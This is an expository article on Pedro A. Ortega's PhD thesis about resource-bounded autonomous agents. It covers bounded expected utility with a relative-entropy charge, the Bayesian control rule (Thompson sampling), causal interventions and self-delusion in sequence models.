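# Pedro A. Ortega's PhD thesis on resource-bounded autonomous agents

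## The two faults the thesis finds in expected utility theory

Pedro A. Ortega's doctoral thesis in engineering at the University of Cambridge, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), concerns the design of agents, which are systems such as robots or programs that act on their surroundings and receive input from them. The designer of an agent rarely knows those surroundings in full and never has unlimited computing power. The standard approach is expected utility theory, in which the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by how probable it thinks the outcome is, then chooses the behaviour with the highest average value. Ortega finds two faults in this theory. Searching for the best behaviour takes more computing power than anyone has, and the theory requires the search to be finished before the agent first acts.

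The title page is dated September 2010, but the project ran for longer. *Old News*, the dated log on Ortega's website, lists a first-year report under nearly the same title in August 2007 and a final draft of the thesis in June 2011. The EconBiz library catalogue dates the finished work 12 July 2011. Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, supervised it. Daniel Braun collaborated closely with Ortega throughout, and the two had already published some of the main results as joint papers. Ortega later led the Safety Analysis Team at DeepMind.

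The thesis has ten short chapters in two parts. The first part presents the established theory of decision and learning, and the second presents Ortega's original work. Ortega admits that the split is rough, because the first part also contains some new material, including a translation of expected utility theory into the language of interacting agents.

### The setting and the received theory

An agent and an environment interact for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle, the agent produces an action from a finite set, the environment returns an observation from another finite set, and both sides see the action and the observation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of actions and observations. An environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history and the action that follows it. Ortega leaves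 out continuous signals, irregular timing and multiple agents because, he argues, the core problems already appear without them.

A policy describes what an agent does and leaves open what the agent is trying to achieve. For that, Ortega goes to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 gave a set of axioms for rational preference. One axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Another requires that two options which agree in some circumstances compare only by how they differ in the rest. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if by consulting two things, a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each consequence, and picking the option with the highest expected utility. In Ortega's translation, a consequence is a complete history, an option is a policy, and a state of the world is a full specification of how the environment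 would respond to anything. The rational agent then picks the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{h} P(h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ runs over all complete histories, $U(h)$ is the utility of a history and $P(h)$ is its probability, given the policy and the agent's predictions about the environment. Nothing in the axioms refers to the effort of comparing the options. The preferences are simply there.

The usual way to find the maximizing policy comes from Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s, and it runs backwards. Every complete history has its utility. One step earlier, the agent can work out the average utility each last action would bring and mark the best. That gives a value to every history one step short of the end, and the same calculation then applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start:

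$$F(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\,F(h a o).$$

These are the Bellman equations, where $F(h)$ is the highest expected utility still attainable after the partial history $h$, and $hao$ is $h$ followed by one more action and observation.

The agent calculates expected utility from its own predictions. If these match the environment, the result is the utility it will get on average, but if they don't, Ortega notes that little can be said about how the two compare. So the agent has to learn, and the standard method is a Bayesian mixture. The designer lists several hypotheses about the environment and gives each a starting weight. The agent predicts with their weighted average, and after each observation it raises the weight of the hypotheses that made the observation likely. Suppose a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and both hypotheses start with a weight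 of one half. After three heads, the odds favour the second hypothesis by 27 to 1, and the predicted chance of another head has risen from 0.50 to about 0.73.

How well does such a predictor do? The answer needs a measure that returns throughout the thesis, the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures, in bits or nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. For a change from an initial distribution $P$ to a final distribution $P'$ it is

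$$\sum_{x} P'(x)\,\log\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)},$$

with logarithms to base 2 for bits and natural logarithms for nats. Going from a fair coin to one that lands heads three quarters of the time costs 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Going from a fair coin to certain heads costs a full bit. The order matters: the way back from the 3/4–1/4 coin to the fair one costs about 0.21 bits. Ortega reads the quantity as the number of bits someone would have to send to change a receiver's knowledge from the first distribution to the second.

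Marcus Hutter, whose work on universal artificial intelligence lies behind much of the thesis, used this measure to prove a bound on prediction error. If the true environment is among the hypotheses and starts with weight $w$, the relative entropy between the true observations and the mixture's predictions, summed over the whole run, never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ nats. For the two coins that is one bit, however many tosses follow. Because the total is bounded, the errors must shrink toward zero. The bound holds under any policy, but it covers only predictions about actions the agent actually takes, so an agent that never pulls a lever can stay wrong about it forever.

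This is why it matters how the agent chooses while it is still learning. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected utility over all the environments it considers possible. To build one, the designer solves the Bellman equations for the mixture of these environments, as if it were a single real environment. The calculation already includes the value of what the agent will learn, because its later predictions reflect the earlier observations. For example, suppose the agent can choose between two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 every time. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With one pull left, A is better, at an expected 0.6 against 0.5. With two pulls left, the Bayes-optimal agent tries B first. Half the time it gets 2 in total, and half the time it gets nothing from B and switches to A for 0.6, which averages 1.3 against 1.2 for pulling A twice.

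### AIXI and the insects

Hutter took this construction to its limit in his 2004 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. His agent, AIXI, is Bayes-optimal, and its mixture contains every computable environment, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. In the preface to his thesis, Ortega recalls his astonishment at first reading about an optimal solution to the problem of artificial intelligence, an agent that would learn to play chess, drive cars and discover physical theories. But no machine can compute what AIXI would do. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, places universal AI at the end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. Ortega also returned to the theory in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026), which keeps the mixture over computable hypotheses but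 replaces AIXI's reward maximization with inference.

Ortega first hoped that an uncomputable ideal might still be a useful guide to something smaller. But the approximations of the time were disappointing. Some worked only in narrow domains, while those that aimed to be general could handle only toy problems. Many also used ad hoc methods with no clear justification in the theory. Meanwhile, with very limited resources, spiders build webs, and ants and bees find their way to food through complicated terrain.

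The argument from insects is weaker than it looks. An ant does not have to cope with every computable environment, and much of its competence evolved long before it hatched. Ortega later distinguishes the resources a designer uses to construct an agent from those the agent uses while it runs, and only the latter are small for an ant. Still, the comparison gave Ortega a reason to stop looking for a better approximation and ask whether the theory itself was at fault.

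### The cost of the search

The case for the first fault is a count. Ortega takes about the simplest agent imaginable, with two possible actions and two possible observations, acting once a second for one minute. Each cycle can go in four ways. So there is one history before the first action, four before the second, sixteen before the third, and $4^{59}$ before the sixtieth. The Bellman equations require one decision at each. If a decision counts as one operation, the total is

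$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{59} = \frac{4^{60}-1}{3} \approx 4.43 \times 10^{35}.$$

At $10^{16}$ operations a second, the speed Ortega gives for the fastest supercomputer of the day, this would take about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ years, a hundred times the age of the universe. (Ortega's footnote mistakenly gives $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years, but the computation is infeasible either way.) This estimate already assumes Bellman's method. Searching the policies directly would take far longer, because with two actions to choose from at every history, there are $2^{4.43 \times 10^{35}}$ deterministic policies.

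But the count assumes that every history has to be treated separately, which is often false. In a Markov decision problem the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, so the agent can ignore the rest of the history. Ortega acknowledges that the work then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, which for an agent of this size means hundreds of operations. Learning need not bring back the exponential growth either. Suppose each action pulls one of two levers, and each lever pays out with its own fixed but unknown probability. The agent then only needs to track the number of wins and losses on each lever. Over sixty pulls there are 595,665 distinct situations, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

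The $4^{60}$ figure is so large because nothing is assumed about the environment. Ortega makes much the same point when he says that any rigorous use of the theory has to rely on severe assumptions about the domain. Such assumptions may be fine for a factory robot, but they are a real problem for the agent the thesis is about, which is supposed to adapt to surroundings nobody has described in advance.

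### Choosing before the first observation

The second fault is that, in every version of the theory above, the agent must choose its policy before its first action. As Ortega puts it, the agent has to "know how it will act under all potential situations". Bayesian learning does not change this. Although a Bayes-optimal agent is uncertain about its environment, it has already planned how it will respond to anything it might learn.

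An agent that settles its policy beforehand can still adapt as well as any agent can, given its starting weights. If computation used no resources, this would lose nothing, because whatever the agent might sensibly decide later is already included in one of the complete plans it could have picked at the start. The requirement is a problem only when planning takes a lot of computation, so the second fault depends on the first. Ortega treats the two in a single section, and opens the next chapter by attributing the heavy computation to having to search so large a set of policies before any interaction.

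The timing does matter, though. The Bellman equations start from the last step, and the value of the first action depends on everything that might follow it, so the agent has to evaluate a whole minute of possible futures before its first move. Most of those futures never happen, but the agent can't save work by waiting for observations to show which decisions it will face.

Most engineers, as Ortega describes them, respond to these faults by keeping maximum expected utility as a gold standard and building approximations to it. Many economists regard it as a simple but inaccurate idealization that captures enough of how people decide to be worth using. Ortega instead follows the bounded rationality tradition, which goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, and holds that a decision theory needs new foundations if it leaves out the resources used in deciding.

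The engineers have a better case than Ortega allows, because they can compare two approximations by the utility each earns in trials, even if nobody can compute the optimum. But expected utility theory gives them no way to decide whether a slightly better policy is worth another hour of computing, because it doesn't count computation against utility. Ortega aims for a theory that does, and that reduces to ordinary expected utility theory when the penalty for computation is zero.

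The second part of the thesis addresses each fault separately. Bounded expected utility accounts for the resources the search uses by subtracting from expected utility a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the agent's final and initial behaviour. The Bayesian control rule addresses the timing by having the agent start acting while it is still uncertain which policy is right and use its observations to narrow the choice.

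## Charging for choice in units of information

To weigh the resources a search uses against the value of what it finds, a designer has to express both in the same unit. Ortega starts with the resources and argues from physics that bits are the right measure.

### Why a change of distribution takes work

A single gas molecule in a box with a piston at the bottom is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half. Pushing the piston up to the middle forces the molecule into the top half, but this takes work because the molecule keeps striking the piston. At constant temperature, compressing the space from a volume $V$ to a smaller volume $pV$ takes work proportional to $-\log p$, which is also the information gained by learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened (one bit for a half, two bits for a quarter). The work is therefore proportional to the number of bits the piston fixes.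 Ortega applies the same reasoning to a coin turned heads up, an open door and a train facing north. Each of these stores one bit, but the energy required increases from the molecule to the train.

The argument also covers partial choices. Suppose the box has four sections, and the molecule is in them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Closing off the first section halves the volume, which takes one bit of work, and the relative entropy between the old and new probabilities is also one bit. Ortega therefore treats relative entropy as the general measure of the work needed to change a distribution, whether or not the change ends in certainty.

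This argument concerns energy, while the first fault of expected utility theory concerned computation. To connect them, Ortega considers a machine that runs for $T$ steps with $S$ bits of memory. Laid out in time, the machine is a chain of $T$ circuits, each passing its state to the next, and about $T(S+1)$ bits travel along the chain. Running time multiplied by memory then looks like an amount of communication. But Ortega labels this part of the thesis speculative and knows of no proof that computing a function amounts to communicating it. Physics doesn't establish the connection either. At room temperature, a bit ideally requires about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, far less than real computers use, so something other than this ideal figure must determine the penalty per bit that matters to an agent.

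### The largest of ten numbers

Ortega's main evidence that relative entropy tracks computing effort is a small example. An array holds the numbers 1 to 10 in shuffled order, and the task is to pick the largest. An algorithm inspects $M$ of them and keeps the largest it has seen. Before the search, every position is equally likely to hold the largest number. After the search, the algorithm is more likely to have chosen one of the larger numbers.

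| Numbers inspected | Chance of picking the 10 | Average value picked | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 8.25 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 50% | 9.17 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 70% | 9.63 | 2.18 |
| 9 | 90% | 9.90 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 100% | 10.00 | 3.32 |

The last column rises almost linearly with the number of comparisons (the correlation is 0.9991), while the average value rises more and more slowly. Ortega then evaluates each option by $V - \alpha\rho$, where $V$ is the average value, $\rho$ is the relative entropy and $\alpha$ is the utility subtracted per unit of information. It is best to stop after three numbers when $\alpha$ is 2 per bit, after five when it is 1, and after seven when it is 0.5. Inspecting all ten is worthwhile only once $\alpha$ falls to about 0.213, because the tenth number adds 0.1 to the average value and 0.469 bits to the relative entropy.

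The straight line is hard to reconcile with Ortega's statement just before it that finding the largest of $N$ numbers yields $\log_2 N$ bits and takes about $N$ comparisons, which makes the effort exponential in the bits. Both statements are true of the cases they describe, but the exponential one matters more because the straight line is a feature of short arrays. In an array of 1,000 numbers, the first 9 comparisons yield about 2 bits, 99 comparisons yield about 5.3, and all 999 yield about 10. If bits grew in proportion to comparisons, 99 comparisons would yield 22.

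Ortega offers an explanation for the exponential cost, which he again labels speculative. Relative entropy measures the bits a designer would receive from someone who already knows the answer. Without that help, the designer has to search, and Ortega guesses that this takes a number of bits exponential in $\rho$. If so, a charge proportional to $\rho$ increasingly understates the cost as the search gets harder.

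### Reading preference off probability

So far $\alpha$ is just a multiplier that somebody chose. Ortega tries to give it a firmer basis by deriving the exchange rate between utility and information from three axioms. They apply to a "free" system, meaning one that sets the probabilities of its own events. Write $u(A \mid B)$ for the utility gained when $A$ happens, given $B$. The axioms are:

- The gain is a real number that depends only on the probability $P(A \mid B)$.
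- Gains add up. The gain from coffee and a croissant is the gain from coffee plus the gain from a croissant once one has the coffee.
- The more probable event has the larger gain.

Only one family of functions fits:

$$u(A \mid B) = \alpha \log P(A \mid B), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

To see why, suppose $n$ events occur in a row, each with probability $p$ given the ones before it. Their joint probability is $p^n$, and since gains add, the gain at $p^n$ must be $n$ times the gain at $p$. Among functions that always rise with probability, only positive multiples of the logarithm have this property.

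Ortega derives an agent's preferences from its choice probabilities, whereas Savage starts from preferences and derives an agent that picks the best option. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, every event in Ortega's account lowers utility or leaves it unchanged, and the system favours whatever lowers it least. Oddly, coffee with a croissant can never have higher utility than coffee alone, because the pair cannot be more probable. An option the system never takes has no finite utility at all. In a lottery, losing is much more probable than winning, but nobody prefers it. Ortega excludes such cases because the ticket holder doesn't set the odds. But a free system could also have a bad habit, which would count as a preference under the axioms.

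In the paper version, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) call this reading of probability "teleological", a reading they later dropped. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) apply almost the same axioms to the cost of moving from one state of information to another, in dollars, time or any other measure of effort. The logarithm remains, with its sign reversed. An improbable event is now costly to bring about rather than undesirable, which is much easier to accept. The agent's preferences enter separately as gains or losses.

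### Bounded expected utility

Suppose a system already behaves according to an initial distribution $P_i$ over its options. By the conversion law, this behaviour corresponds to utilities $\alpha \log P_i$. A designer now adds a task, with a utility $U(x)$ for each option $x$. Adding the two sets of utilities and converting back to probabilities gives the final behaviour

$$P_f(x) = \frac{P_i(x)\,e^{U(x)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x P_i(x)\,e^{U(x)/\alpha}.$$

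This is also the distribution that maximizes

$$\sum_x P_f(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_x P_f(x) \ln \frac{P_f(x)}{P_i(x)},$$

which Ortega calls the bounded subjective expected utility. Any other distribution $P$ falls short of the maximum by $\alpha$ times the relative entropy from $P_f$ to $P$. (Ortega defines the charge with base-2 logarithms but writes the solution with the exponential function. The two match only with natural logarithms, so $\alpha$ here is a price per nat.)

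With three options of utilities 0, 1 and 2, a uniform starting distribution and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The average utility is 1.58 and the charge is 0.27, leaving 1.31. Always choosing the best option would give a utility of 2 but incur a charge of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, leaving 0.90, which is less than the 1 the agent gets on average without deliberating.

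As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the best option. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, $P_f$ approaches $P_i$. At any positive $\alpha$, every option that starts with some probability keeps some. For the ten numbers in the array search, at 0.213 per bit, the formula gives the 10 a probability of about 0.96. The search was certain to find the 10 at that rate because it can only take whole looks, and the last look was worth taking.

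For an agent that acts repeatedly, Ortega applies the charge to each action and solves backwards from the last step, as with the Bellman equations. In the notation used for those equations, with $P_0$ for the initial policy, the value of a history becomes

$$F_\alpha(h) = \alpha \ln \sum_a P_0(a \mid h)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,F_\alpha(hao)\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the logarithm of the sum becomes a maximum, and the new equations reduce to the Bellman equations. When $\alpha$ is very large, the agent keeps its initial policy. Although the objective penalizes computation, the new equations don't shorten the calculation, because a designer who solves them exactly still has to visit every possible history.

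Ortega calls this the control method, in which the designer fixes the starting behaviour and looks for the best final one. The same expression can also be used for what Ortega calls estimation, where the final distribution is fixed, usually because it describes the environment, and the designer looks for the best starting distribution. Because $U$ is averaged over the fixed distribution, expected utility is constant and the designer only has to minimize relative entropy. The solution is to make the starting distribution equal to the final one, which reduces the relative entropy to zero.

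Ortega admits that this sounds too obvious to be useful, but it is less obvious when the designer doesn't know which environment is the real one. The distribution with the smallest average relative entropy to the candidates is then their weighted mixture, which is also what a Bayesian learner uses to predict. For the two biased coins from earlier, the best first prediction is a fair coin, with an average relative entropy of 0.19 bits. In an interacting agent, Ortega uses control for the actions and estimation for the observations, so that an outcome's high utility doesn't lead the agent to predict it.

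Much of the mathematics predates the thesis. Ortega credits Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen, who had already used free energy and reference distributions to choose actions. They studied systems that move randomly when uncontrolled, and penalized the controller for the relative entropy between the controlled and uncontrolled motion. Ortega and Braun later derived this as a special case of their framework, in which the randomness comes from the decision-maker's limits and can remain even in a deterministic environment. A developer who trains a language model to maximize reward minus a relative-entropy penalty for departing from the original model is maximizing the same expression, with the reward as $U$ and the original model as $P_i$.

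### From optimizing to running out of time

Maximizing bounded expected utility seems harder than the original problem the agent couldn't solve, since the agent must now also keep track of the resources it uses. In the thermodynamics paper, Ortega and Braun respond that the agent should not reason about its limits at all. It searches at random for the best option until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. This departs from the thesis, where the designer makes the trade-off deliberately.

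In Ortega and Braun's example, a decision-maker draws numbered balls from an urn with replacement and keeps the highest number so far. If a ball has a chance $F$ of showing no more than $v$, then the highest of $m$ draws is no more than $v$ with probability $F^m$. In one illustration, the numbers run from 1 to 10, each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, and it is best to stop after about 35 draws. More draws concentrate the choice on high numbers, much as a larger $1/\alpha$ does in the formula, so Ortega and Braun interpret $1/\alpha$ as the number of samples. They also prove that the gap between the two distributions shrinks exponentially as the number of samples increases.

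The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though, because both distributions end up with all their weight on the best option and so must converge. Before that point they can differ a great deal, because a search by comparison depends only on the order of the numbers, while the formula depends on their size. If the array contained 1,000 in place of the 10, a search of five numbers would still find it half the time, but the formula at $\alpha = 1$ would almost always pick it.

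Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note a better way to turn the formula into a procedure: an agent can draw a choice from exactly the right distribution without evaluating every utility. The simplest such method is rejection sampling. The agent draws an option from $P_i$, accepts it with probability $e^{(U - U_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects. With utilities 0, 1 and 2 and $\alpha = 1$, this takes about two draws on average, even if there are a million options at each utility. A bounded agent can therefore save a lot of work if it knows $U_{\max}$ and needs only a choice that is good on average. But the expected number of draws is never below $2^\rho$, with $\rho$ in bits, so the effort does grow exponentially with the information, at least for this method.

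This kind of random choice also fits Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. Braun and Ortega (2014) found that the formula's policies are compatible with a rule that accepts any action whose utility is close enough to the best.

### An imaginary opponent

The charge also has an interpretation unrelated to computing. Ortega remarks in the thesis that relative entropy could be seen as the risk of a gamble. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) extend this by letting the conversion factor be negative for events the agent doesn't control. The agent then treats its environment as an opponent that prefers whatever is worst for the agent but also has limited resources. If the environment makes the choice in the three-option case and $\alpha = -1$, the situation is worth about 0.69 to the agent, compared with 1 for an indifferent environment.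 As $\alpha$ approaches zero from below, the value falls to 0, the worst case, and the agent is planning by the minimax rule of game theory.

Ortega and Lee showed that even the ordinary charge, with a positive $\alpha$, is equivalent to a game. The agent picks its probabilities first. An imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount from the value of each option, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The adversary does best by subtracting most from the options whose probability the agent has raised most. In the three-option case with $\alpha = 1$, it subtracts 0.69 from the best option and adds 0.31 and 1.31 to the other two, so all three are worth 1.31 and the agent gains nothing by moving probability between them. If the agent had put all its probability on the best option, the adversary would have subtracted 1.10 from that option, leaving the agent with 0.90.

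These numbers are the same as before because the two problems are mathematically equivalent. That gives a designer a second reason to use the formula, since an agent that spreads its choices has some protection if the utilities are wrong. But it also makes the formula weaker evidence about an agent's resources. An agent that chooses with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 may be short of computing time, or it may have plenty and distrust its utilities, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

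### Is relative entropy a computing cost?

The most serious objection to the theory is that relative entropy depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs or behaviour, while the computing resources needed depend on how the agent gets from one to the other. For example, someone who gives even odds that White can force a win from the opening position in chess would gain one bit of information from learning the answer, the same as from a coin toss. Working out the answer by search, however, would take an astronomical number of steps. In the thermodynamics paper, Ortega and Braun still leave the theory's relation to running time and memory for future work.

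Ortega presents this independence from method as an advantage because it lets a designer reason about resource use without analysing any particular algorithm. That is reasonable within one family of problems, where more bits generally mean more work and $\alpha$ can be fitted to experience. But it gives no reason to expect the same $\alpha$ to hold for chess and for coin tosses, or even for short and long arrays. The result also depends heavily on the starting distribution. If an agent begins with a good habit, the calculation counts almost no resource use and leaves out the resources used to acquire the habit.

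Other accounts of bounded rationality apply a penalty directly to computation. In metareasoning, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to develop, an agent treats each computation as an action with its own benefits and penalties. Suppose the agent is searching the ten-number array and knows which numbers are in it. If the first number is a 9, only the 10 could improve on it, and one more look adds 1/9 on average. If the first number is a 2, another look adds 4 on average. If each look subtracts 1, the agent stops in the first case and continues in the second, whereas a search of fixed length takes the same number of looks in both. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, applies a related idea to whole strategies, looking for the one that makes the best use of a mind's limited computing.

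Both approaches require knowing which computations are available and what resources each one uses, and a designer facing an unknown environment may not know this. Metareasoning also uses resources, because estimating the value of the next computation takes computing. The agent then has to decide how much estimating to do, which leads to a regress. Ortega and Lee say the fundamental difference from Russell's approach is that their agent cannot reason about the resources it uses. This avoids the regress, but it also means the agent cannot decide when its search ends.

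## Acting before the right policy is known

A penalty on information gives an agent a reason to stop searching early, but the agent must still finish searching before it first acts. Ortega removes this requirement by letting the agent be uncertain about its policy in the same way as it is uncertain about its environment.

This creates a problem that a conventional agent doesn't have. If different hypotheses recommend different actions, then each action is statistically linked to the hypotheses, and an agent applying Bayes' rule would treat its own actions as evidence about them. Chapter 8 of the thesis explains why the agent must not do this.

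### Seeing and doing

Ortega begins with an experiment involving two urns. The left urn holds one white ball and three black balls, and the right urn holds three white balls and one black ball. First, a fair coin toss determines whether the urns swap places. Next, a random mechanism removes one urn, keeping the mostly black one with probability 3/4 regardless of its position. Finally, someone draws a ball from the remaining urn.

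An onlooker who missed the first stage sees that the left urn is still there. This is evidence about the swap, because the mechanism is more likely to keep the left urn if the mostly black one is still on the left. But if the onlooker steps in and chooses the left urn, the mechanism plays no part, so the choice is no evidence of what happened earlier.

| | Chance of no swap | Chance of a white ball | Chance of no swap after a white ball |
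|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that the left urn remains | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Choosing the left urn oneself | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The ball is evidence in both cases. Someone who chooses an urn learns nothing from the choice but can learn from its result.

Ortega calls setting a variable oneself an intervention, a term he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl draws the variables as a graph and deletes the arrows into the one being set. Ortega draws a tree, with one level for each stage of the experiment and a probability on every branch. To intervene at a stage, he gives the chosen branch a probability of 1, whichever path led there, and leaves the branch probabilities at other stages unchanged. The probabilities of past events therefore stay the same, while those of future events depend on the choice. In 2020, Tim Genewein, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind published algorithms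 for this kind of reasoning on trees.

The calculation requires knowing the order of events, which a table of joint probabilities doesn't contain. If the choice of urn came first and influenced the swap, the table could be the same, but choosing the left urn would make the probability of "no swap" 3/4.

An agent updates by conditioning on its observations and intervening on its actions. An agent with a single fixed policy can ignore this distinction between observations and actions, because its policy gives the same actions under every hypothesis. Ortega notes that this is why causality plays no role in agents that simply maximize expected utility.

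### The control rule

The ninth chapter puts this update to use. An operation mode is a hypothesis about the environment paired with the policy meant for that environment. Each mode $\theta$ therefore gives a probability for the next observation and a probability for the next action. If $w(\theta \mid h)$ is the weight of a mode after history $h$, the Bayesian control rule is

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} w(\theta \mid h)\,P(a \mid \theta, h),$$

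$$w(\theta \mid hao) = \frac{w(\theta \mid h)\,P(o \mid \theta, h, a)}{\sum_{\theta'} w(\theta' \mid h)\,P(o \mid \theta', h, a)}.$$

The second line contains the probability of the observation but not of the action. An agent can follow the rule without calculating the sum in the first line. It draws a mode at random according to the current weights, acts using that mode's policy, and updates the weights when the observation arrives.

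In the earlier two-lever example, A always gives 0.6, and B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. In one mode B gives 1 and the policy is to pull B. In the other B gives 0 and the policy is to pull A. The agent draws a mode at random and follows its policy. If it pulls B, the result shows which mode it is in. If it pulls A, it gets 0.6, as it would in either mode, so the weights stay equal and it draws again. Over two pulls it gets 1.225 on average, compared with 1.3 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 1.2 for pulling A twice. The agent gives up some utility compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, but it never has to compare plans by what it might learn from them.

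Now suppose that two equally likely modes choose action $a$ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If an agent counts its own actions as evidence, taking $a$ raises its weight for the first mode from 0.5 to 0.9 before it has received any observation. It then repeats $a$ with probability 0.82, which raises the weight to 0.99. Even if the observations are always equally likely under both modes, this agent becomes almost certain of one of them, and half the time it is the wrong one. With the same observations, the control rule would keep both weights at 0.5.

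Ortega relates uncertainty about one's own policy to an old distinction in economics between risk, where the odds are known, and ambiguity, where they aren't. For example, a bettor might win a dollar for correctly calling a coin toss. The coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, and the second kind of coin is three times as likely as the first. A conventional bettor averages the two possibilities, puts the chance of heads at 5/8 and calls heads. Ortega's alternative bettor comes to believe in one coin or the other, with probability 1/4 for the first and 3/4 for the second, and calls tails or heads accordingly. This bettor always expects to win 3/4 of the time, which Ortega considers an advantage because a decision maker has only subjective beliefs to go on.

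But the bettor wins 3/4 of the time only if the belief matches the coin. If the bettor draws the belief at random, as the control rule does before any observation, the bettor wins 9/16 of the time, which is worse than always calling heads. The rule can make up for this only through what the agent learns later and the planning it avoids.

### Where the rule comes from

The thesis presents the control rule as a consequence of bounded expected utility. Ortega applies the estimation form of the theory to both actions and observations, with a reference model of the agent as the fixed distribution. As in any estimation problem, the solution is the reference model itself, so the rule does not depend on the utilities or the price of information.

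The derivation is also somewhat circular. Its reference model is already the mixture of operation modes, with past actions treated as interventions, so the derivation returns the control rule that Ortega built into that model. The link between the thesis's information penalty and its control rule is therefore mostly formal.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2010) gives a better derivation, which uses neither utility nor $\alpha$ and starts from the separate modes instead of their mixture. Each possible environment has an expert, an agent designed for it. The designer wants one agent that stays as close as possible, on average, to whichever expert is the right one. If closeness is measured by the relative entropy of actions and observations, added up over time, with past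 actions treated as interventions, the control rule is the only solution.

With the two modes above, the mixture takes $a$ half the time, and its distance from the right expert's choice is 0.53 bits. Committing to one expert gives a distance of zero if that expert is right and 2.54 bits if it is wrong, an average of 1.27 bits.

Ortega and Braun also solve the problem without interventions and get the agent that learns from its own actions. Minimizing relative entropy therefore doesn't prevent this error by itself, so the designer has to add the causal argument separately.

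The criterion also measures disagreement with an expert, not lost utility. An agent that follows the rule never takes an action that every mode's policy rules out. If a third lever paid nothing but revealed whether B pays, no expert would pull it, because each already knows the answer. The agent therefore wouldn't pull it either, however many pulls remained. Ortega and Braun leave open whether to see the rule as optimal by a new standard or as a heuristic approximation to Bayes-optimal control.

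Every mode must also come with a finished policy. Ortega and Braun suggest computing the best policy for each environment in advance, but they acknowledge that this is often intractable. With levers it is trivial, since the best policy is to pull the lever with the highest average reward. For the one-minute agent in the first section, with no assumptions about the environment, solving a single mode by Bellman's method would still take $4.43 \times 10^{35}$ decisions. Under the rule, the agent doesn't have to plan how it will learn, but someone must still plan what to do in each known environment. Ortega and Braun avoid this in some problems by treating the long-run values of actions as the unknowns. The agent infers these values from its rewards, and the policy is then to take the action with the highest value.

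### An old method under a new name

Long before the thesis, in 1933, the statistician William Thompson proposed choosing between two medical treatments by drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. This method is now known as Thompson sampling. Ortega's chapter on the control rule doesn't use that name, but it lists probability matching as related work, along with a 1997 thesis by Jeremy Wyatt, who proposed choosing each lever according to how likely it is to be the best. Ghahramani suggested the name "Bayesian control rule".

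Ortega later adopted the rule's usual name, Thompson sampling. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) present it "not as a heuristic, but derived from first principles". The derivation extends the method to policies that are random or depend on the whole history. For an ordinary set of levers, though, the causal argument changes nothing, because the hypotheses in Thompson sampling normally describe only the environment. They assign no probabilities to actions, so there is nothing to leave out of the update. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about control theory and reinforcement learning in general, where researchers treat an action as a setting that selects a distribution over observations. The causal distinction matters once a designer models actions and observations together, as in modern sequence models.

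### Self-delusion in sequence models

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with words. With enough recordings of an expert at work, it can predict the expert's next action, and it can then act by carrying out its own predictions. Ortega and colleagues, then at DeepMind, argue that this goes wrong when the expert knew something that the model can't observe.

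In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. From recordings that leave out this knowledge, a model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts, it picks a box at random, adds the choice to its history and predicts with certainty that whichever box it picked contains the prize, although the correct probability is one half. As with the urns, the expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was only because the expert already knew.

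The problem disappears if the model can observe where the prize is, and it shrinks if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues accept that this may make the effect negligible in many practical domains.

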